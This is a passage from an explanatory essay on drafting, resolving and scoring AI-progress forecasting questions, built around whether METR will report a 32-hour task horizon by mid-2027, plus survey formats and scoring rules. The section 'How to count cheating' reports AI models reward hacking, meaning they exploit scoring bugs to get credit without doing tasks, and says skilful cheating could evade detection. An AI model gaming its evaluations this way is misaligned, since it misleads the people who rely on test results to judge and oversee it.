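The conversion is very uncertain. Across Costa's interval, 32 hours on the old version converts to anything from 33 to 72 hours on the new one. His paper is a single-author preprint, and he acknowledges that his method treats the old horizons as exact, although METR's error bars on them are wide. Leaving out one model at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. He estimates that detecting a slope that differs from 1 by 10% would take about 31 models measured on both versions. The seven models for which METR's January announcement lists both horizons give a slope of about 1.26 by the same method. Costa collected his figures in August, after METR had corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which may explain the difference. The longest of those horizons was only about five hours, so any conversion at 32 hours is an extrapolation. It's safer to choose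 a version, or a rule for choosing one, than to rely on converting later.

The slope is one result of a larger audit. Costa assembled a record of 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026 to see whether public evidence could support forecasts that link computing power to ability. Only seven of the 62 had both an estimate of training compute (the amount of calculation that went into building the model) and a METR 50% task horizon. Companies had kept the compute figures secret for most of the closed models, including all those from 2026 in his sample. None of the 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had a METR horizon in his record. (METR had in fact measured several of these, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, before it introduced Time Horizon 1.1. Costa's record uses the 1.1 figures.)

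Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record, or 73.2%, came from METR's programme. He chose the 62 systems himself and did not attempt a complete list, so the percentage describes only his record. Those 52 results share tasks, reviewers and methods, so one mistake at METR can affect all of them. If METR's programme stops, question writers may also have no comparable source to use instead.

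### Harness, spending limit and tester

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, came out on the same day and differ because they used different harnesses. The harness used for the higher score has features OpenAI designed to manage context, the text a model can see as it works. The ARC Prize Foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models, while OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. A question about whether any model would score 90% by the end of 2026 could have resolved either way, depending on which score counted.

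Both scores are useful, but a question writer needs to choose one. She should pick the neutral harness to compare models over time, since it gives them all the same conditions, and accept any harness to find out what AI can do with the best available help.

The criteria should state the spending limit in a separate sentence, because a model with more computing power can work longer and try more approaches. Costa's list of what a forecast should report includes the harness, the tools, the grading method and the computing budget. The question writer can accept any budget, or set a maximum cost per task if she wants to know whether the ability is affordable.

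METR picks a harness for each model after trying it on a small practice set. It limits the time and text for every run, and later checks whether those limits were too tight. When METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to a system called Inspect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. The difference in the underlying scores was statistically significant for o3 but not for Sonnet, so chance may explain Sonnet's rise. Requiring one harness would exclude much of METR's normal practice, so the 32-hour question should allow whatever harness METR uses for its main estimate.

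The organization that publishes a result may not have run the test. In its report of 5 November on AI development at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A question that counts anything METR reports may therefore include a company's measurement of its own models. Companies know their models best and may get better results from them, but they also benefit from high scores. A question about METR's task horizon should require METR to have run the test.

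### How to count cheating

An AI model sometimes gets credit for a task without doing it, for instance by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses software and manual checks to search its runs for signs of reward hacking. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide how to score them.

How cheating runs are scored used to be a detail, but it determined the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's June 2026 estimate of the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider these figures robust, but two of them are above 32 hours, so a loosely worded version of the 32-hour question might already have resolved "yes" in June.

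Scoring these runs as failures may make the 11.3-hour estimate too low, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. But leaving the runs out could make the model look better than it is, since it may be most likely to cheat on the tasks it finds hardest. Counting the runs as successes would measure something other than the ability to do the tasks honestly.

For the 32-hour question, the best rule is to count cheating as a failure, because an employer who receives a faked result still has to get the work done. The rule can only cover cheating that METR detects, though, so a model that cheats more skilfully could still get a longer time horizon than its abilities justify.

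### Released and internal models

Companies' internal models can be well ahead of the ones they sell. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. METR drew on results from these models for its November report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says he thinks these results rule out a reading that the public models alone would allow, in which Anthropic made one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. He notes that including the internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

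The 32-hour question is about ability, so it should include internal models. A question about what customers can use should exclude them. The choice may make little difference in practice, because METR describes its tracker as covering public models and its policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public. But METR now sometimes gets access to internal models, and a report could contain a horizon for one of them. A figure that METR has calculated but redacted should not count, because readers could not check it.

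The criteria should also specify whether early versions of a model count. METR's May entry was for "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", and without a rule someone could argue that this was not yet the model in the question.

### Threshold and rounding

The success rate specified in a question affects whether anyone can measure the outcome. When an early version of Mythos reached the top of METR's range in May, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at the "arbitrary 50% success level". At 80%, he wrote, METR's existing tasks left plenty of room. His point was about the models' reliability, but it also applies to drafting questions. An 80% question with a threshold of a few hours would have stayed within the range METR could measure. The 32-hour question uses the more familiar 50%, so resolving it means dealing with estimates near or beyond the test's limit.

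METR gives a best estimate with a 95% confidence interval, so a question needs to specify whether the best estimate or the lower end of the interval has to reach the threshold. In January the best estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, so the lower end was a little over half the estimate. If the lower end had to reach 32 hours, a model with a similar interval would need a best estimate of about 60 hours, almost twice the threshold. Using the best estimate is simpler, but a model could then reach the threshold through a lucky measurement.

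Even the best estimate depends on the human times being right, and in January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 32 hours could mean anything from 14 to 74. Resolution criteria can't remove this uncertainty, but they can make clear that the resolver should use METR's figure anyway.

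Rounding matters when a result is close to the threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of the corrected FrontierMath, and OpenAI reported this as 98%. If the threshold were 98%, the answer would depend on which figure the resolver used. The usual solution is to use the most precise figure available, without rounding it.

### The date that counts

A model's release, METR's test of it and the publication of the result can be months apart. METR runs the model six times on each task, about a thousand runs in all, and often has to restart some because the software or a task breaks. Testing takes at least one to two weeks after the initial setup. METR tested the early version of Mythos in March 2026 and added it to the tracker on 8 May.

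If the release date counts, a question about models released by June may have to stay open until autumn, waiting for METR's results. The measurement date is worse, because METR does not always make it public. Anyone can check the publication date, and using it lets the resolver close the question on time. But a model released in May 2027 could meet the threshold and not count because its result was published after the deadline, and forecasters should allow for that in their probabilities.

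The question's author must also decide when a published figure becomes final. In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14 and a half hours. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its regularization (a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape). The correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6 fell to about 12 hours. A question about whether any model would reach 14 hours could have resolved "yes" in February because of the error.

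One solution is to use the figures as they stand on the deadline. METR then has some time to find its mistakes, and the resolver does not have to reopen the question whenever METR finds another one. But if METR replaces a figure because it moved to a new set of tasks, and not because it miscalculated, the old figure should still count, since it was right for the old set.

### When the source fails

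OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability, in February 2026. Its researchers had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A forecasting question about whether OpenAI would report a score of 95% by the end of the year would probably have resolved "no" because OpenAI had stopped using the test, regardless of how well its models could program.

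Metaculus advises question writers to decide in advance what happens if a source stops publishing. Switching to another source works well for something like GDP, which several organisations measure in similar ways, but badly for a task horizon. Another group's figure would be based on different tasks and different people's completion times, and even METR's own two versions differed by up to 57% for the same model. The 32-hour question should therefore name a backup place to find METR's figures, such as an archived copy of its website, but no substitute for them.

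A question writer should annul a question only as a last resort, when it has lost its meaning, for example because METR starts to use "50% time horizon" for a different quantity. Annulment leaves every forecast unscored, so annulling too easily takes credit away from people who anticipated the problem. A forecaster may have given the 32-hour question a low probability because she expected METR to run out of long tasks. If METR does run out and publishes nothing, she deserves credit for that forecast.

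Once people have forecast, the question writer should change the criteria as little as possible. Metaculus strongly discourages changes after a question opens, because they may affect details that earlier forecasters relied on. When it does make a change, it typically notes it in the question and the comments. If METR releases a version of its test in spring 2027 that nobody anticipated, the question writer may want to add a rule for it. But by then she and the people asking for the rule will know roughly which answer each possible rule would produce. It's better to apply the existing rules, even if they fit awkwardly, and open a second question about the new version.

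### The wording and the intent

These rules tighten the wording, as Metaculus recommends, so that the resolver has little discretion. But even a tightly worded question can resolve spuriously.

METR could easily report a time horizon of 33 hours while AI still could not take over most four-day assignments in a real office. Naam argues that tests like METR's favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to mark the answers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models.

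In that case the resolver should still answer "yes". The forecasters gave their probabilities for the written event, and some will have allowed for the gap between tests and real work. If the resolver may overrule the wording whenever the result seems unimportant, forecasters have to predict her opinion too. The companion questions about other kinds of work are a better way to deal with the gap between tests and real work.

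Reading the criteria strictly also has limits, because no author can foresee everything and each extra rule is another chance to make a mistake. It helps to include a sentence stating the question's purpose. The resolver can use it when the rules don't cover a case or can be read two ways, but not to override a clear rule. People are also more likely to read only the headline when the criteria are long, so the headline should match the rules.

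### The criteria for the 32-hour question

**Will METR report a 50% task horizon of at least 32 hours for any AI model by 30 June 2027?**

The purpose is to find out whether METR's main test shows that an AI model can complete self-contained tasks, mostly in software, that would take a skilled person four working days.

1. The figure must appear on METR's website, whether on the tracker, in a post or report, or in a data file. Press reports, social media posts and other people's calculations from METR's data do not count.
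2. The figure must come from the version of the test that METR presents as its main one on the day of publication. A horizon for a single field of work does not count, and neither does one that METR has inferred from another measure, such as a capability index.
3. Any test harness and spending limit that METR uses for its main estimate is acceptable.
4. METR must have run the test itself.
5. Runs in which METR detected cheating count as failures. If METR publishes several figures for a model, the resolver uses the one that follows this rule. If it publishes only one, the resolver uses that.
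6. Released models, internal models and early versions all count, including any that METR identifies only by a codename.
7. METR's best estimate must be at least 32 hours, or 1,920 minutes. The resolver uses the most precise figure on the website, does not round it and ignores the confidence interval. A general warning that long horizons are unreliable does not disqualify a figure, but a statement that METR does not stand behind that particular figure does.
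8. If METR gives only a lower bound, such as "at least 40 hours", the resolver treats the bound as the estimate. A bound below 32 hours does not count.
9. The date of publication decides whether a figure is in time. The resolver uses figures as they stand at the deadline, with any corrections that METR has made by then, and ignores later ones. If METR introduces a new version of the test, figures that already qualified still count.
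10. If METR's website is unavailable, the resolver uses archived copies. If another organisation takes over METR's test, its figures count as METR's.
11. The resolver annuls the question if METR had already published a qualifying figure before the question opened, or if METR changes the measure so that it is no longer the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. If METR publishes nothing, the answer is "no".
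12. After the question opens, the author may add dated clarifications where the rules are silent, but may not change a rule.

The rule on lower bounds is the most debatable. METR described an early version of Mythos as having a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and it may have to describe much stronger models the same way if its tasks are again too short for them. The question would then stay at "no" even if a model could really manage 100 hours. That outcome is defensible, even if annulment might seem fairer, because the question is about what METR reports and every forecaster can know that METR's test has a ceiling.

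| What METR publishes | Outcome, if nothing else qualifies |
|---|---|
| "At least 32 hours", with no best estimate | Yes |
| "At least 16 hours", with no best estimate | No |
| A best estimate of 36 hours, with an interval from 15 to 140 | Yes |
| 20 hours if cheating counts as failure, 50 if METR leaves those runs out | No |
| 31 hours 50 minutes in the data file, "about 32 hours" in the post | No |
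| 33 hours in April 2027, which METR corrects to 29 in May | No |
| 33 hours in June 2027, which METR corrects to 29 in August | Yes |

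## Stating the answer as a probability, a range or a distribution

The 32-hour question can only resolve "yes" or "no" (unless the resolver annuls it), so a single probability answers it. A question that asks *when* something will happen needs a range or a distribution. If a forecaster just answers "2030", readers can't tell whether she would be surprised by 2028 or by 2045.

### One probability, a few percentiles or a whole curve

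A single probability suits a question with one deadline or threshold, especially if a decision depends on it. But a near miss scores no better than any other miss. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, describe a forecaster who gives an event a high probability of happening by 7 July. When it happens on 14 July, she gets a bad score, although most people would say she was nearly right.

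A forecaster can state a cumulative distribution, a curve that shows the probability that the event will have happened by each date. But few people have separate opinions about March and April 2034, so most of the curve comes from the formula used to connect the few points the forecaster thought about. Percentiles are a compromise because they show readers only those points.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives percentiles for the arrival date of an Automated Coder. The milestone is reached when the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would keep AI for coding and dismiss its human programmers. The dates assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

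| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for the Automated Coder are a little over two years apart, but their 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that it comes after April 2030, while Lifland gives almost 50%. Readers who saw only the medians would miss most of this disagreement.

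Three percentiles still leave large gaps. Lifland puts 40% of his probability between January 2030 and October 2070, and someone planning for 2035 can't tell how much of it falls before then. Halstead gives two more points that help, 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. According to the longer text of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group's computer model gave 70% and nearly 90% with his inputs, but he thought that was too confident and lowered both numbers to allow for things the model leaves out. Other forecasters who use a model should make a similar allowance, because its output covers only the uncertainty built into it.

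### The share for "later or never"

Many surveys of AI researchers ask each person for three points on a probability curve, then fit a gamma curve, a smooth curve whose shape depends on two numbers, to those points. A gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that the event may never happen. Zhang and colleagues, who used this method, warn readers to keep this problem in mind when interpreting dates in the far future.

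People make the same mistake without fitting a curve. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI never arrives. Her forecast has no 90th percentile, because she thinks there is only an 80% chance that AGI ever arrives. If a form requires a 90th percentile, she has to invent a date that misstates her view.

Leaving out this share can also shift the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives an 80% chance that its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expects it in 2050. If one person gave both answers, her probability of AGI by 2050 would be 40% (0.8 × 0.5). It would reach 50% only when her conditional probability reached 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). Interpolating between 2050 and the experts' conditional 75th percentile, 2065, puts that at around 2057. The headline "experts expect AGI in 2050" would therefore be about seven years too early.

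A forecast can include a line for the chance that the event happens very late or never, such as "after 2100 or never: 20%". Lifland's 90th percentile is October 2070, which leaves 10% for later dates and "never" combined, and readers can't tell how much of that is for "never".

A long tail of late dates is reasonable even for someone who expects the event soon, because it can't come earlier than today but can come much later than expected. The AI Futures Project has given another reason. It expects computing power and the human workforce to grow more slowly further into the future, so if the milestone has not arrived by the early 2030s, each further year would bring less progress than a year does now.

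### The most likely year, the median and the mean

Because of the long tail, three numbers that all sound like "the expected date" can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster writes down these probabilities at the start of 2027:

| When it happens | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | 12% |
| 2028 | 20% | 32% |
| 2029 | 16% | 48% |
| 2030 | 12% | 60% |
| 2031–2040 | 22% | 82% |
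| 2041–2100 | 10% | 92% |
| After 2100 or never | 8% | 100% |

Her most likely single year (the mode) is 2028. Her median is in early 2030, when the running total passes 50%. To get a mean, she has to leave out the last row, because she can't average "never" with a date. If she spreads the probability evenly within each of the other rows, the mean is 2035.

For most purposes the median is the best single number. The mode is the easiest of the three to misread. This forecaster could truthfully call 2028 the most likely year while giving it only a 20% chance. The mode also depends on how she groups the dates. The most likely row in her table is 2031–2040, at 22%, but only because it covers ten years. The mean can move by years if a little probability is on very late dates. Lifland's mean can't be earlier than about September 2032, even if all his probability is as early as his percentiles allow.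 More than four of the six years between his forecast and that date come from the 10% that he puts after October 2070.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, shows how readers can confuse the mode with the median. It has an intelligence explosion in 2027, which many people took for the team's central estimate, but by publication 2027 was no team member's median. It had been Kokotajlo's when the project began in 2024, but his had since moved to 2028, and the other authors' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept the date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year "and because it would be annoying to change", as one author wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the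 modal year.

Several newspapers later compared this mode with newer medians, or with the output of a newer model, and reported that the authors had delayed their forecast. The authors had moved their dates later, but the comparison exaggerated the change. They objected in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, but conceded that they had not reported their old medians very prominently.

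The same post distinguishes the median date from the date a model gives when every input is set to its median. Suppose a milestone needs both a new data centre and a new training method, and each has a 50% chance of being ready by the end of 2029. With both inputs at their medians, the model gives the end of 2029. But if the two are independent, there is only a 25% chance that both will be ready by then, so the true median is later. Forecasters can estimate the true median by running the model many times with inputs drawn at random and taking the median of the resulting dates.

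### Asking for a year or for a probability

A researcher can ask for a date forecast in two ways. In the fixed-years form, the researcher names some years and asks for the probability that the event will have happened by each. In the fixed-probabilities form, the researcher names some probabilities and asks for the year at which the respondent would reach each one. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve, so someone with a settled view should give matching answers. In three surveys of AI researchers, respondents given fixed probabilities gave earlier dates than those given fixed years.

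*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that used both forms for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Some respondents gave the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and others gave the chance within fixed periods. The paper lists these periods as 10, 25 and 50 years, but Zhang and colleagues list them as 10, 20 and 40. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2019 with periods of 10, 20 and 50 years and a slightly easier milestone, in which machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gave each form to half of the respondents and kept each person on the same form throughout.

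| Survey | How much sooner the 50% date was when people had to name years | Type of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 29% | Regression on individual answers |
| 2019 | About 43%, reported as 57% | Regression on individual answers |
| 2023 | 50% (17 years away instead of 34) | Combined forecast of each group |

The fixed-probabilities form made the 2019 timelines about 43% shorter, not "57% shorter" as Zhang and colleagues write. Their regression predicts the logarithm of the time until HLMI, and the coefficient for this form is −0.570. Because *e*^−0.570 is 0.57, timelines in this form were 57% *as long* as in the other. Someone who would have said 40 years in the other form would say about 23 in this one, whereas a 57% reduction would give 17.

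Zhang and colleagues also ask anyone who cites the result to mention that it would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons they made. That would be a good reason to doubt the result on its own, but the effect is probably real because it also appeared in 2016 and 2023. Grace and colleagues report that in 2016 it showed up in all their questions about dates and in pilot studies. Its size is uncertain, since the standard error in the 2019 regression is consistent with anything from about 17% to 61% shorter.

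The form of the question can affect whether researchers seem to have changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 people from the 2016 survey, whose combined 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076. In one test, the shift was statistically significant among those who gave probabilities for fixed years (*p* = 0.03) but not among those who named years (*p* = 0.86). With so few people, this difference may be due to chance, but a survey that used only one form could not have revealed it.

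Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight. In 2023 this put the combined 50% date 24 years away. They average the probabilities for each year rather than the years themselves, so the combined date is slightly earlier than the midpoint between 17 and 34 years.

An individual forecaster can answer in both forms. She writes down the years by which she would be 10%, 50% and 90% sure, waits a day, and then writes down her probabilities for a few fixed years without looking at her earlier answers. If she said 50% by 2030 on Monday and 30% by 2030 on Tuesday, she doesn't yet have a settled view. She should think about why the answers differ, and if she can't decide between them, she can average the two curves and say so. The surveys don't show whether this makes forecasts more accurate, since each respondent saw only one form, but her answer will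 no longer depend on which form she was asked to use. Anyone comparing two surveys should also check that both used the same form.

For very small probabilities, the format of the answer may matter even more. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cites an earlier study by the institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds of "1 in X" with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. One of the institute's researchers replied that this is a special difficulty of measuring low probabilities. That seems right, and it's a reason to use more than one format for them.

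### When a share of the panel became a probability

Bouchard mainly criticized the question behind the 23% figure mentioned earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute published that figure in November 2025 as the chance of rapid progress, and later corrected it. The institute had described three scenarios for AI in 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress) and asked its panelists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched what had happened.

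If a forecaster expects Joe Biden to get 55% of the vote, Bouchard pointed out, that doesn't mean Biden has a 55% chance of winning the election. His chance might be 70% or 90%, and you can't tell which from the vote share alone.

The blogger titotal worked out how far apart the answers could be for one imaginary panelist. Suppose she thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, she gives a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. If it isn't rapid, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" anyway. Her probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is then

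0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361,

or about 36%. If she thinks the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction, it comes to 28%.

The institute had asked for a share of people, however, which is different again. Suppose there are 57 panelists, and she expects 51 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 11 if it isn't. (The post gives these numbers as 49 and 13, but its results fit 51 and 11.) If the institute scores her by the squared distance between her answer and the actual share, her best answer is the mean:

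0.23 × 51 + 0.77 × 11 ≈ 20 people, or 35%.

If the institute scores her by plain distance, her best answer is the median, which is 11 people, or about 19%. The institute used squared distance, according to titotal, so someone who gave rapid progress a 23% chance should have answered 35%.

The original report would have been right if every panelist were certain to judge correctly in 2030. The share choosing "rapid" would then be either 100% or 0%, and the mean of those two, weighted by her probabilities, would be exactly 23%. That assumption might nearly hold for a volcanic eruption, another of Bouchard's examples, but it is much less plausible for "rapid progress" because informed people already disagree about what current AI can do.

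The institute asks panelists to forecast the panel's vote because nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress". In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, but the vote will be a definite number, so the institute can reward accurate forecasts of it. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, also argued that the question separates a panelist's own views from those of the group. A panelist who would call progress rapid whatever happened can still give a useful forecast of what his colleagues will say.

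titotal accepted that some questions have to be scoreable, but denied that this one can separate the two things. An answer of 50% might come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it. It might also come from someone who is sure that progress will be slow and thinks the panel will vote at random. The panelists may not have worked through any of this, and at least one of them, a superforecaster, said afterwards that he had misread the question. Karger maintained that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report. It was one question out of 18, though probably one of the most likely to be quoted.

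titotal's suggested replacement is to ask three things:

- How likely are slow, moderate and rapid progress?
- How likely is each of them to be the panel's most common answer?
- If progress really is rapid, what share of the panel will say so?

Readers want the answer to the first question, and the institute can score the answers to the other two (the last only if progress turns out to be rapid). Answering all three takes longer, but an unscored probability of the right event is more useful than a scored number that readers will mistake for that probability.

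Bouchard also complained that the choices had no option below "slow progress", a scenario that included household robots that could unload a dishwasher in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers anything slower. The wording does allow that, but people who see three scenarios may assume that the slowest is close to the least progress that could happen. A list of scenarios, like a list of dates, should include an explicit option for "less than any of these".

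### Scores for ranges and dates

titotal's example shows that the scoring rule determines which number a sensible person should report. For a yes/no question, the main alternative to the Brier score is the log score. If *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, the score is

−ln *p*,

and lower is better. A forecaster who gives 60% to an event scores 0.51 if it happens and 0.92 if it does not. If she had given it 99% and it did not happen, she would score 4.6, and at 100% her score would be infinite. The Brier score for the same mistake can't exceed 1. Both rules reward honest probabilities, but the log score punishes false certainty much more. This is good for questions about rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters, but a single careless "100%" can ruin someone's whole record.

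Percentiles need the quantile loss. If the forecaster gives *q* as her percentile at level *τ* (0.9 for the 90th), and the outcome is *y*, the loss is

*τ*(*y* − *q*) if *y* is at or above *q*, and (1 − *τ*)(*q* − *y*) if *y* is below it.

This rewards honesty. If she raises her 90th percentile by one hour, her penalty rises by 0.1 when the outcome is below it and falls by 0.9 when the outcome is above it. The two balance when she thinks an outcome below is nine times as likely as one above, which is what a 90th percentile means.

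Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the longest task horizon at the end of the year can serve as an example. Her 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles were about 15, 24 and 40 hours. Compare an imaginary rival with the same median who is much more certain and gives 22, 24 and 26. If the outcome is 40 hours, Cotra's total loss is

0.2 × (40 − 15) + 0.5 × (40 − 24) + 0.8 × (40 − 40) = 5 + 8 + 0 = 13.

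| Outcome | Cotra's total loss | Rival's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| 24 hours | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| 40 hours | 13.0 | 22.8 |

A rival forecaster who gives a narrow range around 24 hours scores better if the outcome is close to 24 hours and worse if it isn't, so a narrow range helps only forecasters who have good reason to be sure. When a quantity grows by doubling, as task horizons do, it's usually better to score the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome. Otherwise the score on one question with a very large outcome can outweigh the scores on all the others.

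For a whole curve, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that the forecaster gave to an outcome of *x* or less, the score is

∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*,

where 1[*x* ≥ *y*] is 1 once *x* has reached the actual outcome *y* and 0 before that. In effect it takes the Brier score for every possible deadline and adds them all up. With yearly steps the integral becomes a sum. Suppose that two forecasters gave these cumulative probabilities and the event happened in 2029:

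| | By end of 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Ben | 60% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Anna's CRPS is 0.1² + 0.4² + (0.7 − 1)² + (0.9 − 1)² + 0 = 0.27, and Ben's is 0.6² + 0.7² = 0.85. Both gave 30% to 2029 itself, so both have a log score of 1.20. Anna's CRPS is better because most of her other probability was on the years next to 2029, while most of Ben's was on 2027. Unlike a single yes/no deadline, the CRPS can therefore account for the near miss between 7 and 14 July.

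However, the CRPS needs a final date. If Anna had put her last 10% on "never", each year after 2030 would add 0.01 to her score, without end. The people running the forecast should decide in advance to stop counting at, say, 2050.

### Combining several forecasters

Suppose five forecasters have medians of 2028, 2029, 2030, 2050 and 2060, and each gives an 80% range that extends one year either side of her median. The two common ways to combine these forecasts give very different results.

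One way to combine the five forecasts is to take the median answer at each percentile, which gives a median of 2030 and an 80% range from 2029 to 2031. The other is to average the five probabilities for every date, which gives a pooled distribution. Its median is also around 2030, but it gives a nearly 40% chance that the event comes after 2048. The first method describes a typical forecaster, who is very confident, and hides the split in the group. Someone planning for the event who doesn't know which forecaster to believe needs the pooled distribution.

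Pooling has disadvantages too. A few careless answers can stretch the tails of a pooled distribution, while they barely affect a median. An average can also be too cautious. If three forecasters each arrive at 80% from separate evidence, someone who had seen all the evidence would usually give a higher probability, but the average stays at 80%.

Zhang and colleagues chose a version of the median for such reasons. They fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, took the median of each of the curve's two parameters across respondents, and used those medians to draw the group's curve. They cite evidence that this makes forecasts more accurate. Grace and colleagues instead pooled the individual curves in 2016 and 2023. When Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on their 2019 data, both gave 50% dates around 2060, but the median method gave a steeper curve and so a narrower range. The choice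 of method therefore matters most for very early or very late dates.

A group's "median forecast" can be the median of a pooled distribution, like the 2023 survey's 2047 date for HLMI, or the middle expert's answer, like the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date for AGI. Anyone reporting a median forecast from a group should say which kind it is.

### The answer to the 32-hour question

A forecaster could simply write "60%" for the 32-hour question, but she will probably get a better number if she starts from a range. Suppose she gives a 90% chance that METR will publish at least one new figure that fits the rules by 30 June 2027. If it does, her percentiles for the longest such task horizon are:

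| 10th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 hours | 27 hours | 44 hours | 80 hours | 150 hours |

On this range, 32 hours falls at about the 34th percentile, so she gives a 66% chance that a published figure would be at least that long. Because she also gives a 10% chance that METR publishes nothing suitable, her probability of "yes" is 0.9 × 0.66, or about 60%. That 10% has the same role as "never" in a forecast of a date, and if she forgot it, she would answer 66%.

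Her range also has to allow for the limits of METR's test. If the test has no tasks longer than 20 hours, METR may report "at least 20 hours" for a much stronger model, and under the rules this counts as 20. She should therefore put more probability on values at the test's limit than if she were forecasting the models' actual abilities.

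## Setting the deadline and the conditions

The forecaster's 60% for the 32-hour question applies only to the deadline of 30 June 2027. The same beliefs about AI would give a different probability for a deadline in March or December.

### How to choose a date

The best starting point is the decision the forecast should help with. Suppose a software company has to decide in September 2027 whether to renew the lease on a large office. If it plans to wait for the outcome of a question about AI, that question has to resolve by August. Many decisions have to be made before the relevant question can resolve. A student choosing a four-year degree now cares about what AI will be able to do when she graduates, so she needs a deadline around 2030 and has to act on the probability.

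The deadline also has to leave time for someone to measure and publish the result. METR added an early version of Mythos to its tracker on 8 May 2026. By the AI Futures Project's dates, that was 31 days after the preview's release and 73 days after Anthropic began using the model internally. METR warns that it may skip some releases. It added models to the tracker on eight dates between mid-November 2025 and early May 2026, then added none before September. A question that covers only a few weeks could resolve "no" only because METR was working on something else.

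In mathematics, official recognition of a solution can take years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes for these seven problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he checked the prize rules, which require a solution to have been in print for at least two years. Only a solution published by the end of 2025 could meet the 2027 deadline, so he gave that date a 2% probability. The Poincaré conjecture is the only one of the seven that mathematicians have solved, and the Clay Institute's announcement came seven years after the solution was published.

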